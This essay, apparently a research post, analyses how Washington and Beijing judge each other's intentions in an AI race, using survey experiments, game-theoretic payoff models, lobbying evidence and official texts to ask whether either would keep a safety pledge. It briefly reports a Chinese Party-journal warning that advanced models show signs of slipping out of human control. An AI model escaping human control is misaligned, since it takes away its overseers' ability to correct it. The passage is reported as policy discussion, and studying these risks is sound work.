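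But officials who plan for the worst can come to believe it. Jervis cites an experiment in which advanced police students saw more violence in ambiguous pictures than beginners did. He suggests that diplomats, whose work includes spotting threats early, may similarly become quicker to see aggression. Jackson, in *Security Dilemma Sensibility And China*, argues that the security bureaucracies of both the United States and China encourage mistrust and pessimistic assumptions. Suspicion can therefore help an official's career, or help an AI company lobby for support against China, even when it harms the country.

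Governments also have good reason to watch a rival's capabilities, because they cannot see its intentions and those intentions may change. Crowe argued in his memorandum that Britain did not have to decide whether Germany planned to dominate, since Germany's growing power would be dangerous either way. A government worried about China's or America's computing power may similarly be thinking of that country's future leaders.

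A rival's capabilities show what it could do, and so how exposed a state would be if the rival broke an agreement, but they are much weaker evidence of whether it would want to break one. A state that fears its rival and a state that hopes to exploit it may both buy as many chips as they can.

Evidence that fits two explanations can also make a government too relaxed. In 1940, Britain and Norway detected German ships moving towards Norway and took their course as confirmation that they were trying to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic. That course fit the invasion of Norway that followed equally well.

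### What Americans and Chinese believe about each other

Historical cases can illustrate these errors but can't show how common they are today. *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024) reports parallel survey experiments that the political scientists Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran on the American and Chinese publics in 2016. Respondents considered one conflict set in the South China Sea and another in Hawaii. The researchers asked some respondents to think first about how the other side saw the situation, to test whether doing so would help.

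Respondents in both countries thought their own side was acting defensively and the other offensively. Chinese respondents viewed American intentions far more negatively than Americans viewed Chinese ones. This difference is hard to explain by correspondence bias alone, since most research finds that bias to be stronger among Americans.

Considering the other side's view made American respondents more willing to respond to de-escalation with de-escalation, but it made Chinese respondents more inclined to escalate. According to Abbe, the Chinese respondents took de-escalation as a sign of weakness, and thinking about the American perspective made them more likely to see American actions as displays of resolve instead of trust.

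Other research complicates this result. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), which also uses data from Chinese and American experiments, reports that perspective-taking reduced support for escalation. *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, a study of nearly 5,000 Americans, found that considering a foreign country's viewpoint increased support for international agreements, although party loyalty weakened the effect. None of these results shows that people became more accurate. Landau-Wells points out in *Effort versus accuracy* that researchers have not clearly understood whether trying harder to see threats as others do leads people to see them correctly.

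American opinion of China has also changed since 2016. Abbe cites Pew Research Center surveys in which the share of Americans who called China an enemy peaked at 42 per cent in 2024. The share with a favourable view rose from 14 per cent in 2023 to 27 per cent in 2026, but 71 per cent still had an unfavourable view. She suspects that Americans might now respond more like the Chinese respondents.

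Reminding people of reasons to feel reassured doesn't seem to help much either. *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?* (Bell and Quek, 2025) surveyed both publics in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. It prompted respondents to think about four things that scholars expect to calm such fears: the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, economic ties, nuclear weapons, and the possibility that each side is frightening the other. None easily reduced the sense of threat.

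Daniel Ames and colleagues came closer to testing for a perceptual dilemma in a 2012 study that Abbe describes. American adults said they wanted military activity in the South China Sea to wind down, but generally thought Chinese citizens preferred one-sided escalation. Those who felt more similar to Chinese people tended to assume the Chinese shared their preference, while those who felt different relied more on a stereotype of the Chinese as competitive and eager to dominate.

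These answers resemble the ones Plous collected from American senators and have the same weakness. They show what Americans believed about Chinese preferences, but not whether those beliefs were wrong.

One experiment, *An experimental study of intra- and international cooperation*, did compare beliefs with behaviour and found no sign of excessive suspicion. In it, 321 students at an American university and 306 at a Chinese one played a prisoner's dilemma once for money. Each player earned 8 tokens if both cooperated and 4 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 12 and the cooperator 2. Measured in money alone, g was 2 and l was 0.5.

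Chinese students guessed that 53.5 per cent of the Americans playing against Chinese partners would cooperate, and 54.4 per cent did. Americans guessed that 57.3 per cent of their Chinese counterparts would cooperate, but only 46.9 per cent did. The Americans therefore trusted their counterparts too much, though the error narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Both groups made similar guesses about their compatriots, so they do not seem to have considered foreigners more likely to defect.

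About half the students cooperated even though defecting always paid more, which suggests that many valued something besides money. In both countries, students who expected more cooperation were more likely to cooperate, as players in an assurance game would be. This link was twice as strong among the Chinese students.

Dealing with an anonymous partner over a few dollars is very different from an AI race. But the contrast with the South China Sea studies suggests that Americans and Chinese do not expect the worst of each other in every setting, and that military rivalry may be what makes them suspicious.

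Evidence is mixed on whether governments judge a rival better than students or survey respondents do. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Kertzer combined 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary citizens, and concluded that scholars exaggerate the differences between the two groups. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (2022), by Kertzer and three colleagues, found that small groups were as prone as individuals to several biases that favour conflict.

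On the other hand, Baker (2019) interviewed former American officials about relations with Iran between 2009 and 2016 for *The empathic foundations of security dilemma de-escalation*. He argues that deliberately trying to understand the other side led officials to moderate their positions and widened the range of possible agreements. Sustained effort of that kind may achieve what a single survey prompt cannot.

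### Does a spiral prove bias?

Two peaceful states can frighten each other into an arms race even without the biases that Jervis described. Models by Kydd and by Baliga and Sjöström show that uncertainty about each other can be enough, even when both governments are rational. *Endogenous preferences, credible signaling, and the security dilemma* (2025) reaches a similar result for states whose preferences can change through contact. Each state has an extra reason to risk cooperating, because cooperation may make the other more peaceful, but two benign states can still come into conflict.

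Jervis himself stressed this objection. Seen with one eye, a nearby golf ball and a more distant basketball can look the same size, and someone who misjudges their sizes has not distorted anything. He thought evidence about other states' intentions is often as ambiguous. Winston Churchill was right about Hitler and Neville Chamberlain was wrong, but both men fitted each ambiguous fact into what they already believed.

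Evidence of bias therefore has to come from behaviour that rational uncertainty would not produce, and the experiment by Kertzer, Brutger and Quek offers some. Asking people to consider a rival's point of view gives them no new facts about the rival, so it shouldn't change the choice of someone who has already weighed the evidence properly. But in the experiment it changed choices in both countries, in opposite directions.

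Laboratory games allow a more exact test, because researchers can calculate how much rational players would cooperate. In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2021) found that players could reassure each other with costly signals, as the rational theory predicts, but cooperated less than it predicts. Bias could explain the shortfall, but players might also have held back because they disliked risk, without misjudging anyone.

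Rational doubt and bias can also work together, with doubt starting a rivalry and bias prolonging it. *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), by Carly Wayne, Kertzer and two colleagues, reports a large experiment on how groups and individuals judge an adversary's resolve, or willingness to stand firm. Groups started with higher estimates than individuals and changed them less in response to new information. Resolve is different from a wish to cheat, but if groups judge both in the same way, a cabinet that began with reasonable doubts about its rival could keep them long after the evidence stopped supporting them.

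## What does Washington think Beijing wants from AI, and is it right?

Psychology can suggest how a government is likely to misjudge a rival, but it cannot show whether Washington has misread Beijing. That requires comparing what Americans say China wants from AI with China's plans, spending and public statements.

American writing often joins the claim that China wants to lead the world in AI with the claim that it would break a safety pledge to win. Only the second claim concerns the temptation, g. The first is hardly in dispute. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Lin (2026) notes in *Forged in a Knife Fight* that this goal comes up in nearly every congressional briefing on Chinese AI.

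### What American texts say China wants

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created to study the security effects of trade with China, published its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, with multiyear contracts for leading AI and data-centre companies. All twelve commissioners voted for the report.

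Its findings about China give this proposal limited support. They describe a government that wants to be a world leader in science and technology, stop depending on foreign suppliers, and prepare for a possible war over Taiwan. The key findings on AI cover economic growth and military uses such as unmanned vehicles and decision-making, but don't mention a Chinese attempt to build AGI. In Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), Commissioner Michael Kuiken instead defended the project by saying that everyone seemed to be heading towards AGI and that the United States had to be the first mover. His argument is about the value of winning, so it would apply to any capable rival.

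The commission came closer to the question of cheating when it wrote that Beijing used the promise of talks on narrow shared interests to derail American competition. In late 2023 the two countries agreed to limited cooperation on AI, military communication, drugs and other subjects, and according to the commission China then kept opposing American policies "without changing its own behavior". The commission also accused China of disregarding international agreements in general. A government that treats agreements this way would be an exploiter. But the report covers events only up to 11 October 2024, a month before Biden and Xi's statement on nuclear weapons, so the commission had no concrete AI commitment to test the charge against.

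Later official reports put more weight on theft and dependence. *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report* quotes the commission's 2025 report on China's "systematic and persistent evasion" of American export controls and sanctions. The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on China's bid to control every layer of AI technology, from chips to trained models. AI, chips and data security dominate its 30 recommendations, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026).

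Two days after that report, the chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The House Select Committee on China titled its announcement *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The committees' report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) describes state-backed developers that sell below cost to win market share and make other countries dependent on them. The chairmen write that America is racing to build superintelligence while Beijing uses "stolen intelligence to close the gap". A government with a g below 1 for a limit on training runs could do all of this, since selling cheap models doesn't require building a superintelligence.

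The clearest argument that China would cheat comes from outside government. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". When the superpowers reduced their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, he argues, each kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building a few more would have gained little. If both had gone down to zero, the first to rebuild could have dominated the other. Aschenbrenner thinks an AI treaty would resemble full disarmament, because a lead of a few months might be decisive, and that the temptation to start a secret crash programme would be too great.

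This reasoning puts g well above 1 for both countries. It depends on the size of the prize and hardly at all on China's character, so it implies that the United States would be tempted to cheat too. In that case the two governments are in a prisoner's dilemma, and each is right to distrust the other.

Aschenbrenner also writes that he does not know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions, and he thought in 2024 that it had not yet recognised the importance of AGI. His distrust rests partly on what would happen if the Party won, given its record of repression at home, which is a claim about exposure. Suppose an American government has a g of 0.5 but an l of 10, because losing would mean permanent subordination. Its mistrust threshold is 0.5/10.5, or about 5 per cent, so it should refuse a pledge even if it is 90 per cent sure that China is a security seeker. Someone with these payoffs can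 favour racing without believing that China would probably cheat.

He does expect a deal eventually. Once America was clearly going to win, it would offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting safety rules. China would then have less reason to cheat, because it could no longer win and losing would be less bad. Making losing less bad may matter more, since in the earlier model of a frontrunner and a laggard, a state was more tempted to race when it fell further behind and less tempted when the benefits were shared.

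*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, attributes the danger to fear. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, the three recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. These officials could be security seekers with a very high l, who would prefer an agreement to a one-sided lead and would race only because they expected their rival to.

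*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) calls China an aggressive adversary with the talent, energy and, for now, the chips to compete seriously. The paper seeks a lasting American advantage, although it concedes that superintelligence may be impossible to control. China's chips and energy help show whether it could race, but judging g requires evidence of how Beijing would weigh winning against the risk of losing control.

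### Who promotes the story of a race?

One explanation for the American view of what Beijing wants from AI is that companies have paid to spread it. *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, makes this argument. One of the four repeated it in a Transformer article, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

Much of the evidence concerns companies citing China to justify their requests. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for the Trump administration's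 AI plan, including in its case for looser copyright rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) finds the same appeal in Google's submission and argues that companies and politicians use the race to present safety rules as a sacrifice the country can't make.

The companies have a clear commercial interest. Palantir and Scale AI, which both urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, won defence contracts worth up to $10 billion and $249 million respectively. Wang, then the head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling Trump that America "must win the AI war". Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after publishing his essays, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres.

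In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars of public money so that his company could compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The episode supports the claim that companies exaggerated, but it also shows that at least one official recognized the exaggeration. Transformer's evidence is much stronger on what companies said and gained than on whether they changed anyone's mind.

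The companies have also disagreed about what the race requires. Anthropic has used the Chinese threat to argue for tighter controls on chip exports. Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by exporting its technology. Since lobbyists on both sides cite China, they may be using a fear that officials already have. That fear has sources besides lobbying, including Beijing's 2017 plan.

Not everyone who shaped the policy had a commercial interest in it. In *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025), Paul Triolo traces how a general worry about the misuse of advanced AI in 2021 and 2022 became a specific worry that China would reach AGI first, which led to the export controls of October 2022. Some of the officials behind those controls had worked in catastrophic risk research. Transformer names the foundation Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, as a major funder of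 the think tanks involved, and discloses that the foundation is also its own main funder.

The lobbying evidence is a reason to check claims about China against other sources, especially when they come from a firm that wants a contract or a weaker law. It can't show that the claims are false, because a company can also profit from true ones.

### What China plans and pays for

Chinese policy looks quite different from an AGI race. The government's main blueprint, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It aims to spread AI through industry, strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's top planning agency, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. A country benefits more from using such technologies widely than from inventing them first.

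The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 does promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but the usual Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose" AI. That reading suggests wide application more than a machine that outperforms people at everything.

Chinese laboratories are more ambitious than the government's plans. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI, but Chinese companies have spent far less on it than American ones. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu raised, including from its share listing, with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone put into OpenAI. The comparison is rough because it leaves out what large companies such as Alibaba can spend from their own revenue. Researchers also disagree about how to build AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a Beijing institute for AGI, doubts that ever larger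 language models will lead to it and thinks AI must learn by acting in the physical world. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese developers are competing on measures other than AGI because of industry constraints and state policy.

Beijing has not gathered China's computing power into one project, which a serious state effort to build AGI would probably require. It has also made chips harder to get. After Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, Beijing required companies to obtain approval before buying it, as Graylin reports in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026). Remarks by the American commerce secretary suggested that Nvidia had not yet sold any. A government in a hurry to reach superintelligence would presumably have bought as many as it could, but one that expected a long contest might refuse them to force its companies to use Chinese chips.

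Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has imposed the level of secrecy and technology control seen in the nuclear arms race. They quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". But they also cite an October 2025 NBC News report that Chinese experts and officials were starting to talk about superintelligence.

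Graylin goes further, arguing that American strategy assumes a prisoner's dilemma when a stag hunt would fit better. In his version, the United States is hunting a stag, superintelligence, by itself while China hunts hares, meaning practical uses of AI in factories, hospitals and the developing world. He qualifies this considerably by suggesting that the real situation may be a repeated stag hunt in commerce combined with a repeated prisoner's dilemma in national security. A limit on training the most powerful systems would fall at least partly under national security, so his essay gives less reason to expect China to comply with one than its main argument suggests.

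### Would a China that isn't racing keep a pledge?

A government that isn't racing to superintelligence may not believe that superintelligence is possible, or may not have thought much about it. Its restraint is then weak evidence of what it would do if it changed its mind. The earlier formula, g = (1 − r)W − rC, illustrates this. W is the value of winning alone, r is the risk of catastrophe from racing, and C is the loss from a catastrophe, set at 7 throughout. The other numbers are invented.

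| What Beijing believes | W | r | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is a useful tool, like electricity | 0.8 | 1% | 0.72 |
| Superintelligence is possible and fairly safe | 3 | 10% | 2 |
| Superintelligence is possible and very dangerous | 3 | 25% | 0.5 |

China's plans and budgets suggest that its government has been near the first row. If so, it would give up little today by pledging not to build superintelligence, and it would have little reason to break the pledge. But the pledge would also have to hold if Beijing's beliefs changed. If Beijing came to see AI as the key to military power, it could move to either of the other rows, and its g could rise or fall.

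Aschenbrenner expects it to rise, arguing that a government that takes AGI seriously enough to worry about safety will also see that its power is at stake. This is plausible, but it shows only that W and r would rise together. A larger prize raises the level of risk at which Beijing would prefer the pledge, but a worse catastrophe lowers it. His conclusion therefore holds only if Beijing's estimate of the prize grows faster than its fear of catastrophe.

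The change may come soon. Rhodium Group's December 2026 note *Recursive Self-Denial* puts recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, at the center of the American debate over technology controls, and Chinese officials can follow that debate too.

### What official warnings can prove

Beijing's view of the danger seems to be changing too. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published an essay on global AI governance warning that the most advanced models were already showing signs of slipping out of human control, and that an intelligence explosion might threaten humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, considered this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The same month, the planning agency promised faster AI legislation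 and safety standards for systems from development through use. Xi has also called for AI to stay under human control.

These statements concern r and C, the parts of China's payoffs that its industrial plans leave out. If they reflect what the leadership believes, they are evidence for the third row of the table.

An exploiter could also publish such warnings. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that China is an exploiter, and that 90 per cent of security seekers in China's position would publish such warnings, as would 70 per cent of exploiters, because warnings are easy to issue and make a country look responsible. Out of 1,000 such governments, 280 of the 400 exploiters and 540 of the 600 security seekers would publish them. After reading the *Qiushi* essay, Washington should therefore lower its estimate that China is an exploiter to 280 in 820, or about 34 per cent.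 That is a meaningful drop, but not enough for a government with a mistrust threshold of 20 per cent.

An exploiter that was behind would have a particular reason to sound worried, since it would benefit if the leader slowed down. Some Americans already interpret Chinese warnings this way. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for cooperation on AI regulation, Doug Kelly, head of the Meta-funded advocacy group American Edge Project, said that Chinese propaganda was aimed at persuading Americans to stop building data centres.

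The intended audience helps to distinguish the two possibilities. A speaker at an international summit risks almost nothing by being insincere. *Qiushi*, however, addresses Party officials, who read it to learn what the leadership thinks. If Beijing secretly intended to race, it would be awkward to tell the officials who had to carry out that plan that the race might kill everyone. Hiding the state's real aim in the AI+ Initiative would also cause problems, because local governments and companies act on such plans and would send money and engineers to the wrong places.

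This argument has limits. A government can tell its provinces to put AI in factories and also run a secret programme elsewhere. One essay may represent only one side of an internal debate, and an outsider can't tell which side Xi favours. The planning agency's promise is also ambiguous, because a Party that wants control over everything at home would regulate AI companies whether or not it feared losing control to a machine, and its rules for companies might not bind the army.

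Historians could eventually check Washington's 1955 disarmament speeches against secret minutes. They may never get comparable minutes from China, and in the meantime Beijing has no independent press or opposition party to expose a gap between its words and actions.

### The case that China would cheat

The best case against trusting a Chinese pledge starts from China's capability, and it doesn't depend on showing that China is racing now. Graylin, who opposes the American race, estimates that the gap between the two countries' best models has shrunk from more than a year to two or three months. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding, from September 2026, that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools by itself. The developer rated it about level with Mythos Preview, a model that was considered too dangerous for general release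 five months earlier. China also adds electricity far faster than the United States, which would help it build the largest data centres.

China's apparent lack of interest in superintelligence may therefore be due to a shortage of chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that spreading AI through the economy suits China's strengths, such as its strong industry and plentiful specialised data. A country with few advanced chips would choose this strategy whatever it thought of superintelligence. It might also sign a pledge that held back a better-equipped rival, make its own chips while the pledge lasted, and break the pledge once it could win. Chinese companies would not prevent this, since even Graylin accepts that the state can direct them when it sees a critical national interest.

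Washington also points to China's past conduct. The USCC accuses Beijing of defying World Trade Organization (WTO) rules and using force illegally against Philippine ships. Witnesses at a House hearing in June 2026 said that decades of technology theft had strengthened China and that the theft now targeted AI (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). The House chairmen cite federal investigations that found major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of American models.

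Finally, China could hide a breach more easily than the United States could. Suppose two governments want the same things. Both would have a g of 1.5 if nobody could catch them, and both would lose 1.2 if caught. The first has a free press and a talkative technology industry, so it faces a 60 per cent chance of exposure. Its expected g is 1.5 − 0.72, or 0.78, which makes it a security seeker that will keep a pledge if it trusts the other to do the same. The second can silence journalists and engineers, so it faces only a 20 per cent chance. Its expected g is 1.5 − 0.24, or 1.26, which makes it an exploiter that will cheat.

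### How much of this case survives?

Some parts of the case are much stronger than others. China's evasion of American export controls shows that it wants chips and is willing to deceive to get them. But Beijing never agreed to those controls, so evading them breaks no promise. It did agree to WTO rules, so breaking those counts for more. Even so, a country that breaks a trade rule usually gains money without risking catastrophe, so its conduct is not evidence of how it weighs r and C.

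Copying American models is harder to interpret. The usual method is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Graylin says that laboratories everywhere distil each other's models, and doubts that copying explains most Chinese progress, since researchers in China now publish more than 40 per cent of the world's AI papers. That doesn't excuse the fraudulent accounts, but if both countries stopped training more powerful models, there would be nothing new to copy. Copying is therefore a better reason to guard American laboratories than to refuse a mutual pledge.

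The Zhipu release is more informative, because it concerns a danger and not just an advantage. Graylin says the Chinese government reviews models before they reach the public. If it reviewed this one properly, it either missed the danger or accepted it, and neither is reassuring about China's estimates of r and C. But the danger here was misuse by hackers, and a government might tolerate that and still fear a system nobody could control.

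Current evidence cannot refute the argument about chips, because while China is short of them, a security seeker and a patient exploiter will spend money in much the same way. Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy the H200 is weak evidence for the peaceful interpretation, though it also fits a plan for a longer race.

Washington is therefore right that China wants to lead in AI, but it has little evidence that Beijing has been racing to superintelligence. It is unclear whether China would break a pledge. China's statements have recently become more encouraging, but its secrecy and its record on other agreements are reasons for doubt.

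The argument about secrecy is the hardest to answer, but it applies to a pledge that depends on journalists and whistleblowers for enforcement. In the example above, the closed government would keep its word if its chance of being caught rose from 20 per cent to about 42 per cent. Inspectors could raise the chance that much even without a free press, if Beijing let them in.

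## What does Beijing think Washington wants from AI, and is it right?

Americans who doubt a Chinese pledge worry mainly about secret cheating. Chinese writers more often criticise Washington's open effort to keep China behind. They say much less about whether the United States would honour an AI agreement it had signed.

### Officials and state media

After the two presidents agreed to an AI dialogue in September 2026, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone. He wanted relations based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity" and a central role for the United Nations in governing AI (The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026)). In November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen, Xi urged the two countries to tackle AI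 risks together and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Neither Guo nor Xi said what he thought Washington wanted.

State media are a little more pointed. Global Times' *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative* (2026) argues that no country can deal with AI's risks alone. Beijing Review's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026) asks whether the two powers can stop their rivalry from hardening into "domination or permanent confrontation". Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, was the bluntest. It warned before the summit that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise, according to Thorbecke's *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026).

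All of these sources are close to the government, but they have different jobs. A spokesman welcoming talks has little reason to question the other side's motives, while a state-media account can voice a suspicion that the ministry would rather not express itself. The leadership could easily believe both that the talks are worth having and that Washington will try to use them to slow China down.

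### What the scholars say

Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI with the Brookings Institution since 2019, so its scholars know the American debate well. They also write in English, partly to influence that debate.

Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, makes the containment argument most clearly. In *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, published in April 2026, she argues that Washington no longer thinks staying ahead is enough, and that "slowing competitors is becoming an equally important objective". She worries that governments will use security arguments as "tools of exclusion", with standards and controls that shut out latecomers.

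Two months later she contributed to a CISS collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* She asks Washington to stop viewing every part of AI governance as containment, but she also reports that experts on both sides have similar fears about where AI is heading. She proposes more expert talks, incident channels and joint discussions of safety testing. She would have little reason to propose these if she thought Washington would break any promise it made.

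The other contributors to the collection differ in how hopeful they are. Sun Chenghao thinks both American parties recognise that they need to engage with China on AI, and treats the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as something to build on. Qi Haotian is gloomier about military AI. Qi thinks each side wants to use it to shift the balance in its own favour, and that neither will make concessions on its own initiative. This comes close to describing both countries, including China, as exploiters. Yet Qi also credits the Pentagon with restraint, citing its requirement for human judgement over the use of force and for senior review of certain autonomous weapons.

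In *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with Guancha.cn, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University describes how American aims have widened. The first Trump administration tried to keep technology from individual Chinese companies such as Huawei. The Biden administration targeted the whole process of building advanced AI, from chip design to memory. The second Trump administration also wants the rest of the world to adopt American chips, models and standards. Cai thinks all three approaches rest on the premise that China is America's most important strategic competitor in AI. She still thinks limited cooperation is possible on preventing military miscalculation, testing models and reporting accidents, where neither side would have to reveal its most sensitive technology.

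Less information is available from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank widely thought to be linked to China's intelligence ministry. Li Zheng, a researcher there, wrote for China-US Focus in January 2024 that no one could afford to fall behind in AI. With that remark, Li described a fear any state might have and attributed no particular plan to Washington.

Harsher views appear further from government. In *Chinese Assessments of AI* (2024), Arcesati and Creemers discuss four translated documents. Three come from a deputy science minister, a State Council meeting and a ministry's research institute, and deal mainly with growth, new technology and the risks of AI-generated content. In the fourth, the academics Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong call AI leadership a tool for maintaining American hegemony. Arcesati says such pessimism has become more common in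 China since Washington began restricting chip sales.

Four documents are too few to establish a pattern, and officials may be franker in private. Some academics also have access to officials. Di Dongsheng of Renmin University, for example, has frequent exchanges with the planning agency and the foreign ministry, according to the biography published with *China's AI Strategy*.

### The military writers

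The most systematic evidence on military thinking comes from *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, which analyses 140 Chinese articles published between 1988 and 2022. Most of the writers worked at military institutes, universities and companies, and they included officers and defence engineers.

Chinese defence experts showed little interest in military AI until two events. In late 2014 the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset" strategy, a plan to preserve its military edge with new technology. In 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. An engineer at a state-owned defence electronics company wrote that the Pentagon's strategy was meant to widen the gap with potential opponents. Hu Xiaofeng of the army's National Defence University warned that in AI, "once we can't catch up, we may never catch up", because a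 war might come first.

These writers are describing exposure, as Aschenbrenner was when he imagined a Chinese victory, rather than an American wish to cheat. They also express a good deal of admiration for the American military, treating it as a model to copy and talking more about catching up with it than overtaking it.

They wrote in Chinese for other professionals, so they had less reason than the Tsinghua scholars to reassure Americans. But a frightening rival helps engineers get funding, just as it helps American contractors. None of the articles represents an official position, and the latest is from 2022, before most of the current argument about superintelligence.

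The study also suggests that part of what alarms Washington began as imitation of the United States. Chinese strategists took two White House reports from 2016 as a sign that AI had become a national strategy in America. China's State Council published its own plan the following year, and some analysts find that it closely resembles the American reports. Congressional briefings now cite the Chinese plan as evidence of China's ambition.

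In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Lu Chuanying of Tongji University goes further and dates America's systematic groundwork for AGI to one of those 2016 reports. Lu presents Trump's orders of 2019 and 2025 as later steps in the same strategy. But that report put general AI at least decades away. Lu seems to make the error Jervis described, seeing a single plan in decisions that different people made for different reasons.

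### Would a country that wants to contain China break a pledge?

The suspicion that safety talks are a form of containment is mostly about their terms. A limit on training runs, for instance, might preserve America's lead in chips and models for as long as the limit lasted.

Suppose Beijing gives 60 points to a fair pledge that both sides keep, 20 to an open race, 50 to racing alone and 10 to holding back alone. Its g is 0.75 and its l is 0.25, so it is a security seeker. Now suppose the pledge would freeze America's lead, and so is worth only 45 to Beijing. The gap between the pledge and the race shrinks from 40 points to 25, which raises g to 1.2 (30/25) and l to 0.4 (10/25). Beijing would now break the pledge if it could, although its ambitions and its view of American honesty have not changed. Washington might then conclude that China had wanted to cheat all along.

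Whether Washington would keep the pledge is a separate matter. If Xiao's description is taken literally, and America cares as much about slowing China as about its own progress, then the coefficient ψ in the earlier model of rivalry is 1, so a state's security is its own capability minus its rival's. If racing adds 2 to a state's capability and holding back adds 1, America gains 1 by racing alone, loses 1 by holding back alone, and gets 0 if both countries do the same thing. A pledge would be pointless, because one side's gain is always the other's loss.

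Now suppose racing is dangerous, so that if either country races, both suffer an expected loss of c. A kept pledge is then worth c more than an open race, while racing alone is still worth 1 more than an open race, so g and l are both 1/c. If c is 2, both are 0.5, and the United States is a security seeker that can tolerate a 50 per cent chance of facing an exploiter. If c is 0.5, its g is 2 and it will cheat. So even if Xiao is entirely right about containment, the United States might still keep its word if it feared the race enough.

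### Dominance as a stated aim

Washington does want to lead. It called its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race", and ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Plan* says the document is full of references to "domination". Semafor's *China unveils its own AI action plan* (2025) describes it as explicitly aimed at securing American dominance over Beijing. American companies are also spending heavily on that goal. Cai cites a Stanford estimate that private investment in AI in 2025 was about 23 times as high in the United States as in China, though this excludes the large sums the Chinese state provides.

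Beijing has better evidence that America is racing to superintelligence than Washington has that China is. But without an agreement, security seekers and exploiters both race, so racing doesn't show which one America is. Its talk of dominance leaves its g as uncertain as the 2017 plan left China's.

The Action Plan reveals more about how dangerous the administration thought AI was. It linked federal funding to how lightly each state regulated AI, as Xiao (2025) explains in *Behind America's New AI Policy*. A government that expected a catastrophe would probably have been slower to discourage safety rules. This is only modest evidence of a low r, because many state laws concern matters such as discrimination and privacy rather than catastrophe. Xiao attributes much of the policy to the "tech right", a movement of conservative entrepreneurs and investors who dislike regulation in general.

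### Chips for sale, sometimes

Export controls are the best evidence for the containment argument, because they are meant to limit what Chinese developers can build. Biden's officials called their policy a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict controls on a few critical technologies. Cai objects that officials kept expanding the yard, adding chips, manufacturing equipment, software and high-bandwidth memory. Some company heads also support slowing China. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, writing in August 2026, on the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

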